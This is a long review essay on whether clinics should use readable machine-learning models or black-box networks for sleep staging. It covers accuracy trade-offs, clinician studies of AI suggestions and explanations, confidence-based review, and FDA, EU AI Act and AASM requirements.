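The team assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, even though it was less accurate. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

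Two decades later, the additive model learned the same asthma pattern, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, adds heart disease. It says the old network had probably learned these other patterns too, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had found only the one about asthma.

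An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal this kind of error. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule makes the model's predictions for them more accurate. Removing it would probably lower the AUC slightly while making the model safer. Whether the rule is an error depends on how the model is used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

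The repair relies on human judgment, because the data can't show how patients with asthma would have fared at home. Someone also has to notice that a curve is wrong, which is easy for asthma and pneumonia but would be much harder for an obscure lab test among thousands of terms.

### Raw signals and images

The age column in a table means the same thing for every patient, but the same pixel in an X-ray may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives a model a million of these numbers. Logistic regression would give each pixel one weight, so its answer could change if the patient stood slightly to the left. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so it can find a shadow anywhere in it.

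Before a simple model can use an image, someone has to turn it into meaningful measurements. For example, the 46 measurements in the pneumonia table include chest X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. The additive model received those findings rather than the images. Its high accuracy shows that a simple model can combine X-ray findings with other measurements, but not that it can extract those findings from an image.

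Hu and colleagues describe machine learning as clearly superior on medical images and text, but they cite this as established and don't give the size of the gap. They also don't compare neural networks with the best hand-built features on the same electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), X-rays or tissue slides. A hospital would need that comparison to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

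How much accuracy a simple model loses should depend on how much experts already know about what to measure. If the task is to detect an abnormally fast heartbeat on an ECG, a formula for the time between beats captures nearly all the useful information, and a single threshold may be enough. But nobody can be sure in advance which details of the same ECG help predict who will develop heart failure in five years. A person writing formulas has to guess, whereas a network can search the whole trace for useful patterns if it has enough labeled examples to distinguish them from coincidences.

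### Many models can be nearly as good as the best

There is also a mathematical argument that simple models should often be good enough. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin *θ* of the lowest error. If *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the data, and *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, then

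$$\text{Rashomon set} = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \}.$$

With *θ* = 0.01, for example, it contains every model within one percentage point of the best accuracy.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models (2019)* argues that if the set of models that predict about equally well is large, it is likely to contain a simple one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, illustrates this with a complicated, wavy curve that predicts well, as does every curve close to it. Some of those curves are smoother, and if the set extends far enough around the wavy curve, it will include one simple enough to read. The argument holds only if the simpler class of models can closely approximate the complicated model, which a tree with four tests on single pixels cannot do for a network that recognizes tumors.

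### How noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen, Rudin and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noise in the outcomes makes the Rashomon set larger. Noise here means anything that makes the outcome unpredictable from the inputs. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes because one of them catches an infection.

Suppose four models predict a yes-or-no outcome, and a random 30% of the outcomes are then reversed. A model with accuracy *a* on the original outcomes now has accuracy 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*), or 0.3 + 0.4*a*.

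| Model | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Within 2 points of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95% | 68.0% | Yes, in both cases |
| Tree with 30 tests | 94% | 67.6% | Yes, in both cases |
| Tree with 4 tests | 91% | 66.4% | Only with noise |
| One test | 85% | 64.0% | No |

Noise has reduced every gap by 60%, so the four-test tree is now in the Rashomon set, although neither the tree nor the network has changed.

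Noise also affects training, and this is the main concern of Semenova and colleagues. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes each model's errors more variable. For the network in the table, the variance of the error on a single patient rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048 to 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218.
2. With more variable errors, a model can look good on the training patients by luck and then do worse on new ones.
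3. The analyst notices this during validation and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all possible models is nearly as good as the best one in that class. An even simpler model among them may then do just as well.

They proved some of these steps under stated assumptions and tested others on real data. When they added noise to four datasets, they selected shallower trees by cross-validation. When they reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of depth-4 trees in the Rashomon set rose on average as noise increased. Across 19 datasets, simpler model classes had a larger share of good models.

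That last finding compares models only with the best of their own class, so it doesn't establish that simple models match networks. Nearly all one-test trees might be within a point of the best one and still be ten points worse than a network. Only validation, in step 3, can show whether the simpler class is accurate enough. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

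Even when a good simple model exists, a program may not find it. Rudin points out that the usual method for building trees chooses one test at a time and never checks whether a different tree would be better overall. Newer programs search for the best small tree and can finish within minutes. The older method could be one reason single trees did badly in the 2019 review, since most trees at that time were built with it.

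Rudin goes further and says that complex neural networks have made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The evidence from 2026 doesn't support a claim that strong. In Wu and colleagues' data, TabPFN predicted repeat fractures with an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.810 for CatBoost, one of its closest competitors. Rudin could reply that neither Wu and colleagues nor Shaktah and colleagues tested the simple models she recommends, such as small additive models and optimized trees. The large gaps in the new benchmarks show that logistic regression can fall short, so we don't yet know whether a better interpretable model would close them.

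### Where does sleep staging belong?

Rudin contrasts noisy tabular data with computer vision, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models (2024)* likewise gives labels that follow exactly from a complicated function as an exception to the usual pattern. But labels can be noisy whether or not the inputs are raw. A model that predicts five-year survival from a tissue slide has raw inputs and a very noisy outcome, so the noise would favor a simple model while the lack of known features would favor a neural network.

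Sleep staging also has raw inputs and noisy labels, but experts have partly written down what to look for. This explains why the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depended so much on the features. The loss was about 15 points with 96 yes-or-no questions, but only a few points with 1,048 measurements of mostly healthy sleepers.

The source of the noise also affects what similar scores mean. When the noise comes from chance, as in whether a patient dies, no model can recover the lost accuracy, so a simple model that matches a network's score is as good at predicting that outcome. In sleep staging, much of the noise comes from the technicians' labels, so a network's advantage can be larger than the difference in scores.

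Noise also can't explain the differences between sleep stages. On ISRUC, boosted trees with hand-built features fell furthest behind networks on N1, probably because the manual describes that stage in terms that are hard to turn into formulas. Technicians disagree most on N1, so if noise were the main influence, simple models should come closest to networks there.

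## Do clinicians decide better with a model they can read?

The scores so far are for models working alone. In a clinic, a technician can review the labels and change them, so a less accurate model could still lead to a better final record if its errors are easier to catch. On ISRUC, SERF's tree labeled 80.5% of epochs correctly and the U-Time network 84.0%. Over a night of 960 epochs, the tree would make about 187 errors and the network about 154. For the tree to lead to a more accurate final record, the technician would have to correct at least 34 more errors than with the network, plus one more for every correct label changed to a wrong one.

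This can only happen if the technician reads and understands the model's reasoning, notices when it has led to a wrong label, and leaves the correct labels alone. The user studies in sleep medicine tested neural networks with post-hoc explanations, or suggestions with no explanation. None gave scorers a small decision tree or a short linear model, so they are only indirect evidence about readable models.

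### How scorers treat a suggestion

*World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of unexplained suggestions. Sixteen technicians scored one hour of sleep, recorded simultaneously by standard PSG and by a home device that patients put on themselves. They scored each recording once without suggestions and once with a suggested stage on half of the epochs. All the suggestions came from a human scorer, with some deliberate errors added, but the software presented half of them as coming from AI. The AI label made no significant difference to accuracy.

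| Recording | No suggestions | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PSG | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Home device | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

The technicians still chose the right stage on most epochs where the suggestion was wrong. They relied on the suggestions more when scoring recordings from the home device, which most of them had never scored before. The wrong suggestions may not explain all of the drop in accuracy, because some were for epochs where the human source had disagreed with the majority, and those epochs are probably harder to score.

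The technicians took about two seconds per epoch, and only slightly longer when the suggestion was wrong. The hour they scored was unusually clean, but at that pace probably no one would read a model's reasoning. If following one path through a tree took five seconds, following one for each of the 960 epochs would take 80 minutes.

### Explanations of sleep stages

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, first asked ten technicians why they didn't use automatic staging. Most said they deleted the computer's labels and scored the night themselves, and half named the lack of explanations as the main barrier. Eight wanted explanations based on the patterns they had learned to look for.

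The researchers then built such explanations for a CNN that reads one EEG channel. The display drew boxes around possible spindles and K-complexes, marked each slow wave with a block, showed the strength of alpha waves as a surface, and highlighted the parts of the signal the network was most sensitive to. Nine technicians scored short pieces of the ISRUC recordings twice, once with the network's labels alone and once with the explanations added.

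The explanations raised macro F1 from 60.2% to 61.3%, which was not significant. The four technicians with less than five years' experience improved from 56.8% to 60.6%, a borderline result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians also gained most from explanations and experts did not improve significantly.

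However, the explanations didn't help technicians catch the network's errors. The network was wrong on 121 of the 392 test epochs, and Hwang and colleagues report the same detection rate, 28.5%, with and without explanations, although the counts printed beside it don't match.

The design of the display may explain this. To avoid clutter, it showed only the evidence for the stage the network had chosen, even when that stage was wrong. If the network mistook N3 for N2, the technician saw boxes around supposed spindles but no blocks marking the slow waves.

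Seven of the nine technicians found the system helpful, and some said the explanations made them trust the network more, even when they disagreed with it. One experienced technician ignored the system because looking at anything besides the EEG took too long, but the study didn't measure scoring time.

### Explanations of arousals

Kraft and colleagues measured time, but on a different task. Eight professional scorers marked arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep visible in the EEG. A neural network suggested where each arousal began. There were two versions of this assistance, both using the same black-box network. In the version that the paper calls "white box", the scorers also saw the network's confidence, its decision threshold and a post-hoc map of the signals that had influenced it.

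Each scorer worked under four conditions. In two, they marked the arousals without help and then used the network to check their work. In the other two, they had the network's suggestions from the start. The F1 scores below compare the resulting marks with the clinic's original labels, the kind the network was trained on.

| Suggestions | Explanations | F1, network alone | F1, scorer with network | Ratio | Median time |
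|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a later check | No | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| As a later check | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| From the start | No | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| From the start | Yes | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 min |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the network as a later check. That figure compares the ratio of the scorers' F1 to the network's F1 with explanations (0.90) and without them (0.69). The scorers' own F1 rose by 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the gain arose because the network did worse on the recording with explanations. When scorers had suggestions from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without.

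Each condition also used a different patient's recording, and all eight scorers had the same recording in each condition. The effect of the explanations therefore can't be separated from the effect of the patient. This is also true of the times, although the explanations probably did slow scorers down, because scorers were instructed to engage with them.

A second comparison used the scorers' own consensus instead of the clinic's labels. The average F1 was 0.57 with or without the network's help. With help, the scorers found about 13 more of the 76 consensus arousals but also added about 34 false ones. They accepted many suggestions and rarely deleted a mark of their own. This consensus is not very reliable, because the scorers' unaided marks agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.12), but the comparison gives no evidence that they could tell the network's good suggestions from its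 bad ones.

The scorers nevertheless trusted the network more with explanations, rating their trust at 8.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 7.3 without them. The higher rating was slightly above their confidence in their own manual scoring (8.4). One scorer, who said that the network had marked 95% of arousals correctly, accepted its suggestions and went from 156 false marks to 236.

All eight also said they fully understood the explanations. Yet according to those explanations, the network relied most on breathing and pulse, whereas the manual requires an arousal to be visible in the EEG. Either the network was using the wrong evidence or the explanations were misleading, and Kraft and colleagues concede that they may be misleading for some channels. One scorer suggested giving more weight to the EEG, but understanding the explanations didn't seem to make most of the scorers question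 them.

### Post-hoc explanations elsewhere in medicine

Research in medical imaging has found a similar result with more readers. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Only the increase from adding the prediction was significant. The surgeons completed the three steps in that order, so looking at the scan again may also have contributed to the final increase.

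Positive results can depend on which cases the researchers included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades clinicians to follow the advice will raise accuracy, including an explanation that would have been just as persuasive for a wrong diagnosis.

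### A model that people could read

The best-controlled test of a readable model involved apartment prices rather than medical decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

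People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected these prices less than people who couldn't, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

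People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model's. Kraft and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software made them think first. A technician who scores an epoch before seeing the model's label might likewise be less likely to accept a wrong one, but would save no time.

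Technicians know far more about sleep than these participants knew about apartment prices, so they might notice an odd epoch without being warned. But they also work faster and make hundreds of decisions in a row. Given these experiments, a clinic has good reason to test a readable model with its own staff before assuming it will help them catch more errors.

### Reading a model before anyone uses it

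Readable models have a better record when experts inspect them in advance. Researchers studying a pneumonia model outside patient care found that it treated asthma as protective. One person can spend hours finding and fixing such a rule, and the fix applies to every future patient.

Post-hoc explanations may also help with this kind of inspection. In *AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging* (2026), a network trained on the Sleep Heart Health Study reached only 55.1% accuracy on 100 stroke patients. Medical experts looked at Grad-CAM heat maps for every epoch from four of these patients. The maps often highlighted movement artifacts or general EEG slowing instead of spindles, K-complexes or changes in alpha waves.

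The accuracy score already showed that the network was failing. The maps suggested why, but they are weak evidence, because in Sandhu and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM maps barely matched the expected brain waves even in healthy people. If the model had been a small decision tree using slow-wave duration, the experts could have read the tests it actually applied.

### Letting the model choose what to review

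A program can also direct a technician's attention by reporting how sure it is, and it doesn't have to be readable to do so. In Vallat and Walker's internal test, YASA was right on 95.9% of the epochs where it gave its chosen stage a probability of at least 80%, and on 62.9% of the rest. Its median accuracy was 87.5%, which implies that roughly a quarter of epochs fell in the less certain group. A typical night of 960 epochs would then divide like this:

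| YASA's confidence | Epochs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | about 715 | about 29 |
| Below 80% | about 245 | about 91 |

A technician who reviewed a quarter of the night would see about three quarters of the errors. The program could also show YASA's second choice, which was correct in 76% of the cases where its first was wrong. The two groups differed nearly as sharply on the external Dreem recordings.

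Clinics can already buy software that works this way. According to *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children*, Somnolyzer marks its confidence with traffic-light colors. The program in *Development of a human-computer collaborative sleep scoring system for polysomnography recordings* does something similar with written rules. It flagged 26.8% of epochs as unreliable, and experts rescored them. Rescoring took 55% less time than scoring the full night, and the final scores agreed with full manual scoring on 88.5% of epochs.

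Finding doubtful epochs helps only if the technician then labels them better than the program did. In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021) tested this on 20 nights. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the five stage probabilities, using the formula for binned Fourier entropy with base-2 logarithms.

The program used an entropy of 1 bit, the value for two equally likely stages, as its threshold for flagging uncertain epochs. An epoch with probabilities of 67% for N3 and 25% for N2, as in the logistic regression example at the start, has about 1.3 bits and would need review.

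An expert rescored only the flagged epochs, which took 60% less time than scoring every epoch. But the average kappa with the reference labels hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.54, and on one night it fell from 0.55 to 0.15. The improvement of 0.28 reported in the abstract assumes that the expert gives every flagged epoch its reference label. The flags were on the right epochs, but the expert disagreed with the reference labels there about as often as the program did.

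A review can also simply shift the program's labels toward the reviewer's own scoring habits. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, the automatic labels had 79.6% agreement with each of two experts. After one expert thoroughly reviewed the labels, agreement rose to 82.2% with that expert and fell to 78.4% with the other.

Reviewers did better when Kang and colleagues limited the review to doubts between clinically distinct stages, such as REM and N3, with the average kappa rising to 0.64. A model's confidence can also help select epochs that are more likely to be staged correctly. The version of U-Sleep adapted to Parkinson's disease in *Fully-automated sleep staging* correctly identified 85% of REM epochs, and 95.5% after the researchers applied a confidence threshold. The threshold still left more than five minutes of REM sleep for 95% of the people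 tested, which the researchers consider enough to check muscle tone when diagnosing REM sleep behavior disorder.

### Would a readable tree guide the review better?

No study has given the same scorers a readable tree and a confidence score on the same nights. A larger model's confidence score is probably better for choosing which epochs to review. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 endpoints, so it can report at most 16 levels of confidence. If 100 epochs reach an endpoint where 70% of the training epochs were N2, the tree labels them all N2 with the same confidence, and a scorer can't tell from it which 30 or so are likely to be wrong.

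Confidence scores miss some doubtful epochs as well. The network in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* flagged about 10% of epochs on a typical night, but only 54% to 61% of the epochs that clearly divided ten human scorers. Confidence scores also can't flag errors made with high confidence, such as the roughly 29 that YASA would make in the example above.

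A tree would be more useful for these confident errors because it gives the technician something to check. One of Hwang and colleagues' technicians noticed from the marked patterns that the network sometimes mistook sweat artifacts for slow waves, and from then on checked every epoch labeled N3 for sweat. A readable tree that showed "9 seconds of slow waves" would allow the same check, and the technician could be sure that this number had determined the label.

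A technician could also combine the two aids by reading the tree's path for only the 245 or so least certain epochs. At five seconds each, this would take about 20 minutes instead of 80. The technician could then add epochs from any stage on which the model is known to make confident mistakes.

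## Do regulators and sleep medicine bodies require an interpretable model?

US regulators, the EU's AI Act and the AASM all allow sleep-staging software whose reasoning nobody can follow. Their rules mostly concern whether the maker discloses how well the software performs and whether a qualified person can overrule it. Both are separate from interpretability, since a neural network can come with published test results and a way to correct its output even if nobody can follow how it works.

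### Which software escapes US device rules?

In the United States, software that helps diagnose a disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

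- **Signals:** it doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from lab-test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
- **Information:** it works with medical information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** it offers recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment.
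- **Review:** it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The review criterion comes closer than any other US rule to requiring a readable model, but a maker can meet it without one. The FDA recommends that the maker state who the software is for and what inputs it needs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected values. The FDA recommends providing this background "regardless of the complexity of the software". At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that even a product built on a large language model may qualify if it lets the professional review the basis for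 its advice.

A readable model would probably meet the FDA's review criterion more easily, though. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the criterion because it doesn't fully disclose its inputs, omits details of the training and validation data, and doesn't show which variables most influenced its advice. With a short logistic regression, the software could list those variables exactly, but with a neural network it would need a post-hoc method.

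This advantage could matter for models that predict risk from a table of patient measurements. FDA officials explained that the agency's January 2026 guidance left the four criteria in the law unchanged. But the FDA said it would no longer enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it, because a doctor would have too little time to review its reasoning.

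### Would a readable sleep-staging model be exempt?

Even an interpretable sleep-staging model would be a device, however simple its method, because it fails the signals criterion by analyzing EEG, eye and chin signals. The FDA gives the example of a program that diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from five consecutive intervals between heartbeats. A person could check that calculation by hand, but the FDA treats five measurements in a row as a pattern, so the program is a device. Software that diagnoses sleep apnea from breathing patterns is also a device.

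Having a person take the measurements probably wouldn't help. Suppose a technician entered the seconds of slow waves in each epoch, and a small decision tree used those numbers to assign sleep stages. The tree would not process the EEG directly, but it would still receive 960 repeated measurements from one night. The revised guidance generally exempts only isolated measurements, such as a blood pressure reading at a clinic visit, from counting as a pattern.

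Software can be regulated as a medical device even if a person does all the staging. Report Studio displays sleep recordings, lets clinicians score them by hand and helps write the report, but has no automatic staging. FDA (2026) cleared it in August as a class II device, the middle of three risk classes, without relying on any clinical data.

A readable model might gain an exemption at a later step, when a doctor interprets the finished sleep report. Under the revised guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on some software that works from a radiologist's written findings, but it does regulate software that does the same job by analyzing the image itself. A program that took total sleep time and REM latency from a signed report and listed possible diagnoses might be treated like the first kind, though this is only an inference from the radiology example.

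### What evidence did cleared products need?

Sleep-staging programs usually reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Innolitics' *OLZ · Automatic Event Detection Software For Polysomnograph With Electroencephalograph* lists 36 cleared products in the category that covers automatic sleep scoring, the latest from March 2026.

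One of them, SleepStageML, is a convolutional neural network that uses only the EEG. Its maker, Beacon Biosignals, tested it on 100 patients aged 19 to 83, with 25 in each of four groups ranging from no apnea to severe apnea. Three technologists independently scored every night, and the reference label for each epoch was the stage that at least two of them chose. According to the FDA summary (FDA, 2024), the network matched this label on 84.0% of epochs, excluding the 2.6% on which all three technologists disagreed.

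The predicate was Sleep Profiler, an older program that computes descriptors of the EEG and uses them to classify each epoch. The summary's comparison table lists the two algorithms as the "same" for regulatory purposes, although Beacon's learns its features and Sleep Profiler's uses formulas. Beacon had to show that its results were no worse.

Here are the shares of each stage's epochs that the two programs found, next to those of the single decision tree that Al-Hussaini and Mitchell trained on hand-built features from ISRUC:

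| Stage | SleepStageML | Sleep Profiler | Decision tree, ISRUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 88.9% | 73% | 82.1% |
| N1 | 58.4% | 25% | 25.0% |
| N2 | 79.8% | 77% | 71.7% |
| N3 | 93.0% | 76% | 78.9% |
| REM | 93.1% | 74% | 74.9% |

Sleep Profiler's figures come from 43 people and imply an overall agreement of about 70%. The tree equaled or beat Sleep Profiler on every stage except N2. This suggests that a readable model could come close to the standard set by some products already on the market, but it doesn't prove that the tree would pass regulatory review, because the patients and reference labels were different. A maker also has to show that its program doesn't assign any stage too often.

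The FDA's standard of substantial equivalence depends heavily on the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. Nox Medical compared version 2 of its program DeepRESP with version 1, which the FDA had cleared eight months before version 2, on 4,030 recordings from US sleep clinics. Version 2 detected 87.5% of N3 epochs, while version 1 detected only 43.1% (FDA, 2025). Version 2 detected slightly fewer REM epochs (82.5% against 84.3%), but the FDA still judged it substantially equivalent.

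The DeepRESP summary gives several pages of agreement figures but describes the method only briefly, as a combination of "artificial intelligence and rule-based models". It also warns professionals to judge for themselves whether the output is reliable for rare diseases, which may be underrepresented in the data.

SleepStageML's clearance allows Beacon to retrain the network, or alter its architecture within limits, without applying again. Each new version must repeat the tests and perform no more than a set margin worse than the original or Sleep Profiler on any stage. Beacon must tell users about the update and its performance. The FDA therefore controls how well the network stages sleep, but allows the network's internal workings to change between versions.

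A person must still be able to correct the result. Under the FDA's definition of this product category, reproduced in RegDataLab's *OLZ — Automatic Event Detection Software For Polysomnograph With Electroencephalograph Class II*, all output is subject to verification by a qualified user. For SleepStageML, that user can be a sleep physician, a sleep technician or a registered technologist. The definition doesn't specify how many epochs the reviewer must check, and in the experiments on suggested labels, reviewers often left errors uncorrected.

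### What does the EU's AI Act ask for?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices, or safety components of them, that need approval from an outside body. EU device law usually requires such approval for software that informs a diagnosis, so a sleep-staging model trained on data would normally be high-risk, whether it is a decision tree or a neural network. A program that only applies rules written by people might fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but it would still have to meet the device law.

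Three articles of the Act bear on interpretability:

| Article | Main requirement | Does it demand a readable model? |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The maker designs the system so that users can interpret its output, and supplies instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and limits | Not explicitly |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on it, and ignore, override or stop it | No |
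| 86, right to explanation | A person harmed by certain decisions can ask the organization that made them what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were | No, and it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices |

Article 13 is the most open to dispute. Its use of "interpret" seems more likely to require that users understand what an output means than that they understand how the model reached it. A clinician can interpret "N3, 67% probability" and use it sensibly without following the network's calculation. The article also requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some permitted systems have no such ability. Courts could still decide that users must understand how the model reached its answer.

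Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it covers only systems on a separate list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. That list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for healthcare services, so a patient refused treatment on the basis of such a system could ask for an explanation. Article 86 gives no such right to a patient whose apnea diagnosis depended on staging software.

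None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, sleep-staging software in the EU must still comply with existing medical device law.

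### What does the AASM require?

*Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine* (Oks, Sachdeva, Davenport and colleagues, 2025) sets out the AASM's current position on AI. The AASM supports "responsible AI integration" and calls for clinical validation, checks that software stays accurate after a clinic installs it, and tools that are easy to use. It also asks for transparency, but it doesn't specify a type of model. The abstract pairs transparency with fairness, and a maker could arguably satisfy both by disclosing its data and results.

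The AASM also certifies automatic scoring software. Its 2023 pilot covered only sleep stages and used a limited dataset, according to AASM's *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program*. The full program opened in 2026 and also tests the scoring of arousals, breathing events and leg movements. A company can seek certification for all four or any one.

In the test, the software scores more than 140 recordings of adult patients from accredited sleep centers, and the AASM compares the results with a standard that 14 registered technologists set. Certification lasts three years. AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program* lists one fully certified product so far, EnsoSleep version 8.3, which was certified in October 2026.

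The AASM says FDA clearance is "only part of the answer", because the 510(k) process compares a product with an older one and often relies on the company's own small samples. Sleep Profiler was tested on 43 people and its scores were modest, which supports that complaint. Scoring by a panel of 14 gives a more consistent reference than scoring by one technician.

The certificate is for performance comparable to human scoring, so a readable decision tree would have to meet the same standard as a neural network and would get no credit for being readable. The certificate doesn't replace human review. Applicants need FDA clearance or a pending application, and under the FDA's category for this software, the output is already subject to verification by a qualified user.

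Some makers of automatic scoring software hope independent testing will win clinicians' trust. Kishan Kishan, a co-founder of the sleep-scoring company Neurobit, told the trade magazine Sleep Review that trust was very low "because people trust another human for an answer", and that a neutral body such as the AASM could give the software credibility. But a certificate based on agreement with other scorers doesn't give technicians the explanations they asked for in Hwang and colleagues' study.

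## Should a clinic accept lower accuracy for a model it can read?

US and EU rules leave the choice of model open, so a clinic has to decide whether being able to read a model is worth some extra errors. Most of the debate is about X-rays, risk scores and drugs. The arguments also apply to sleep staging, but their strength depends on how much accuracy the readable model loses and who checks its output.

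### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin, who makes the best-known case for readable models, argues that simple models often predict about as well as deep networks or boosted trees when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and then reprocessing the data. A readable model can therefore end up more accurate, because people can see what to fix.

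Interpretable models are about as accurate as black boxes on many tables of patient measurements. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, a review of research on muscle stiffness, reports accuracies of 74% to 96% for interpretable models and 87% to 95% for black boxes. Those ranges come from different studies, so the two kinds of model might not be equally accurate on the same patients.

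Sleep staging fits the premise less well. On the ISRUC patients, every model that used only hand-built features was at least five points less accurate than U-Time. Rudin could call the comparison unfair, and does object to judging interpretable models by a tree-building method from 1984. A better search for small trees, or better features, might narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that either would close it.

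Rudin's next premise is that explanations of a black box can mislead. An explanation can't match the black box in every case, because then it could replace the black box. If it is right 90% of the time, a clinician can't tell which 10% to distrust. One reply is that a clinic can ignore the explanations and keep the network.

Rudin's proposals are also more modest than her paper's title, which tells readers to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. One rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. Neither rule would require a clinic to give up accuracy. The weaker one would suit sleep staging, because buyers could see how accurate a small tree is on the same nights.

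Rudin does give a formula that puts a price on readability. It chooses the model *f* that minimizes

$$\text{share of training examples wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

where size could be the number of endpoints in a tree. With *λ* = 0.01, an extra endpoint is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error, or about ten epochs a night. A clinic that asks how much accuracy to give up is in effect choosing *λ*, and the mathematics can't make that choice for it.

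### Attacks on explanations

Two papers from 2021 could be mistaken for arguments against readable models. In fact, both criticize post-hoc explanations.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn of "ersatz understanding". A doctor who sees a plausible rationale for a network's answer may believe they understand the network, although a separate algorithm produced the rationale. A tiny change in the input can also produce a very different explanation. They exempt interpretable models from these criticisms, because the function that gives the answer is also the explanation. But they worry that requiring interpretable models would make medicine give up deep learning and its benefits.

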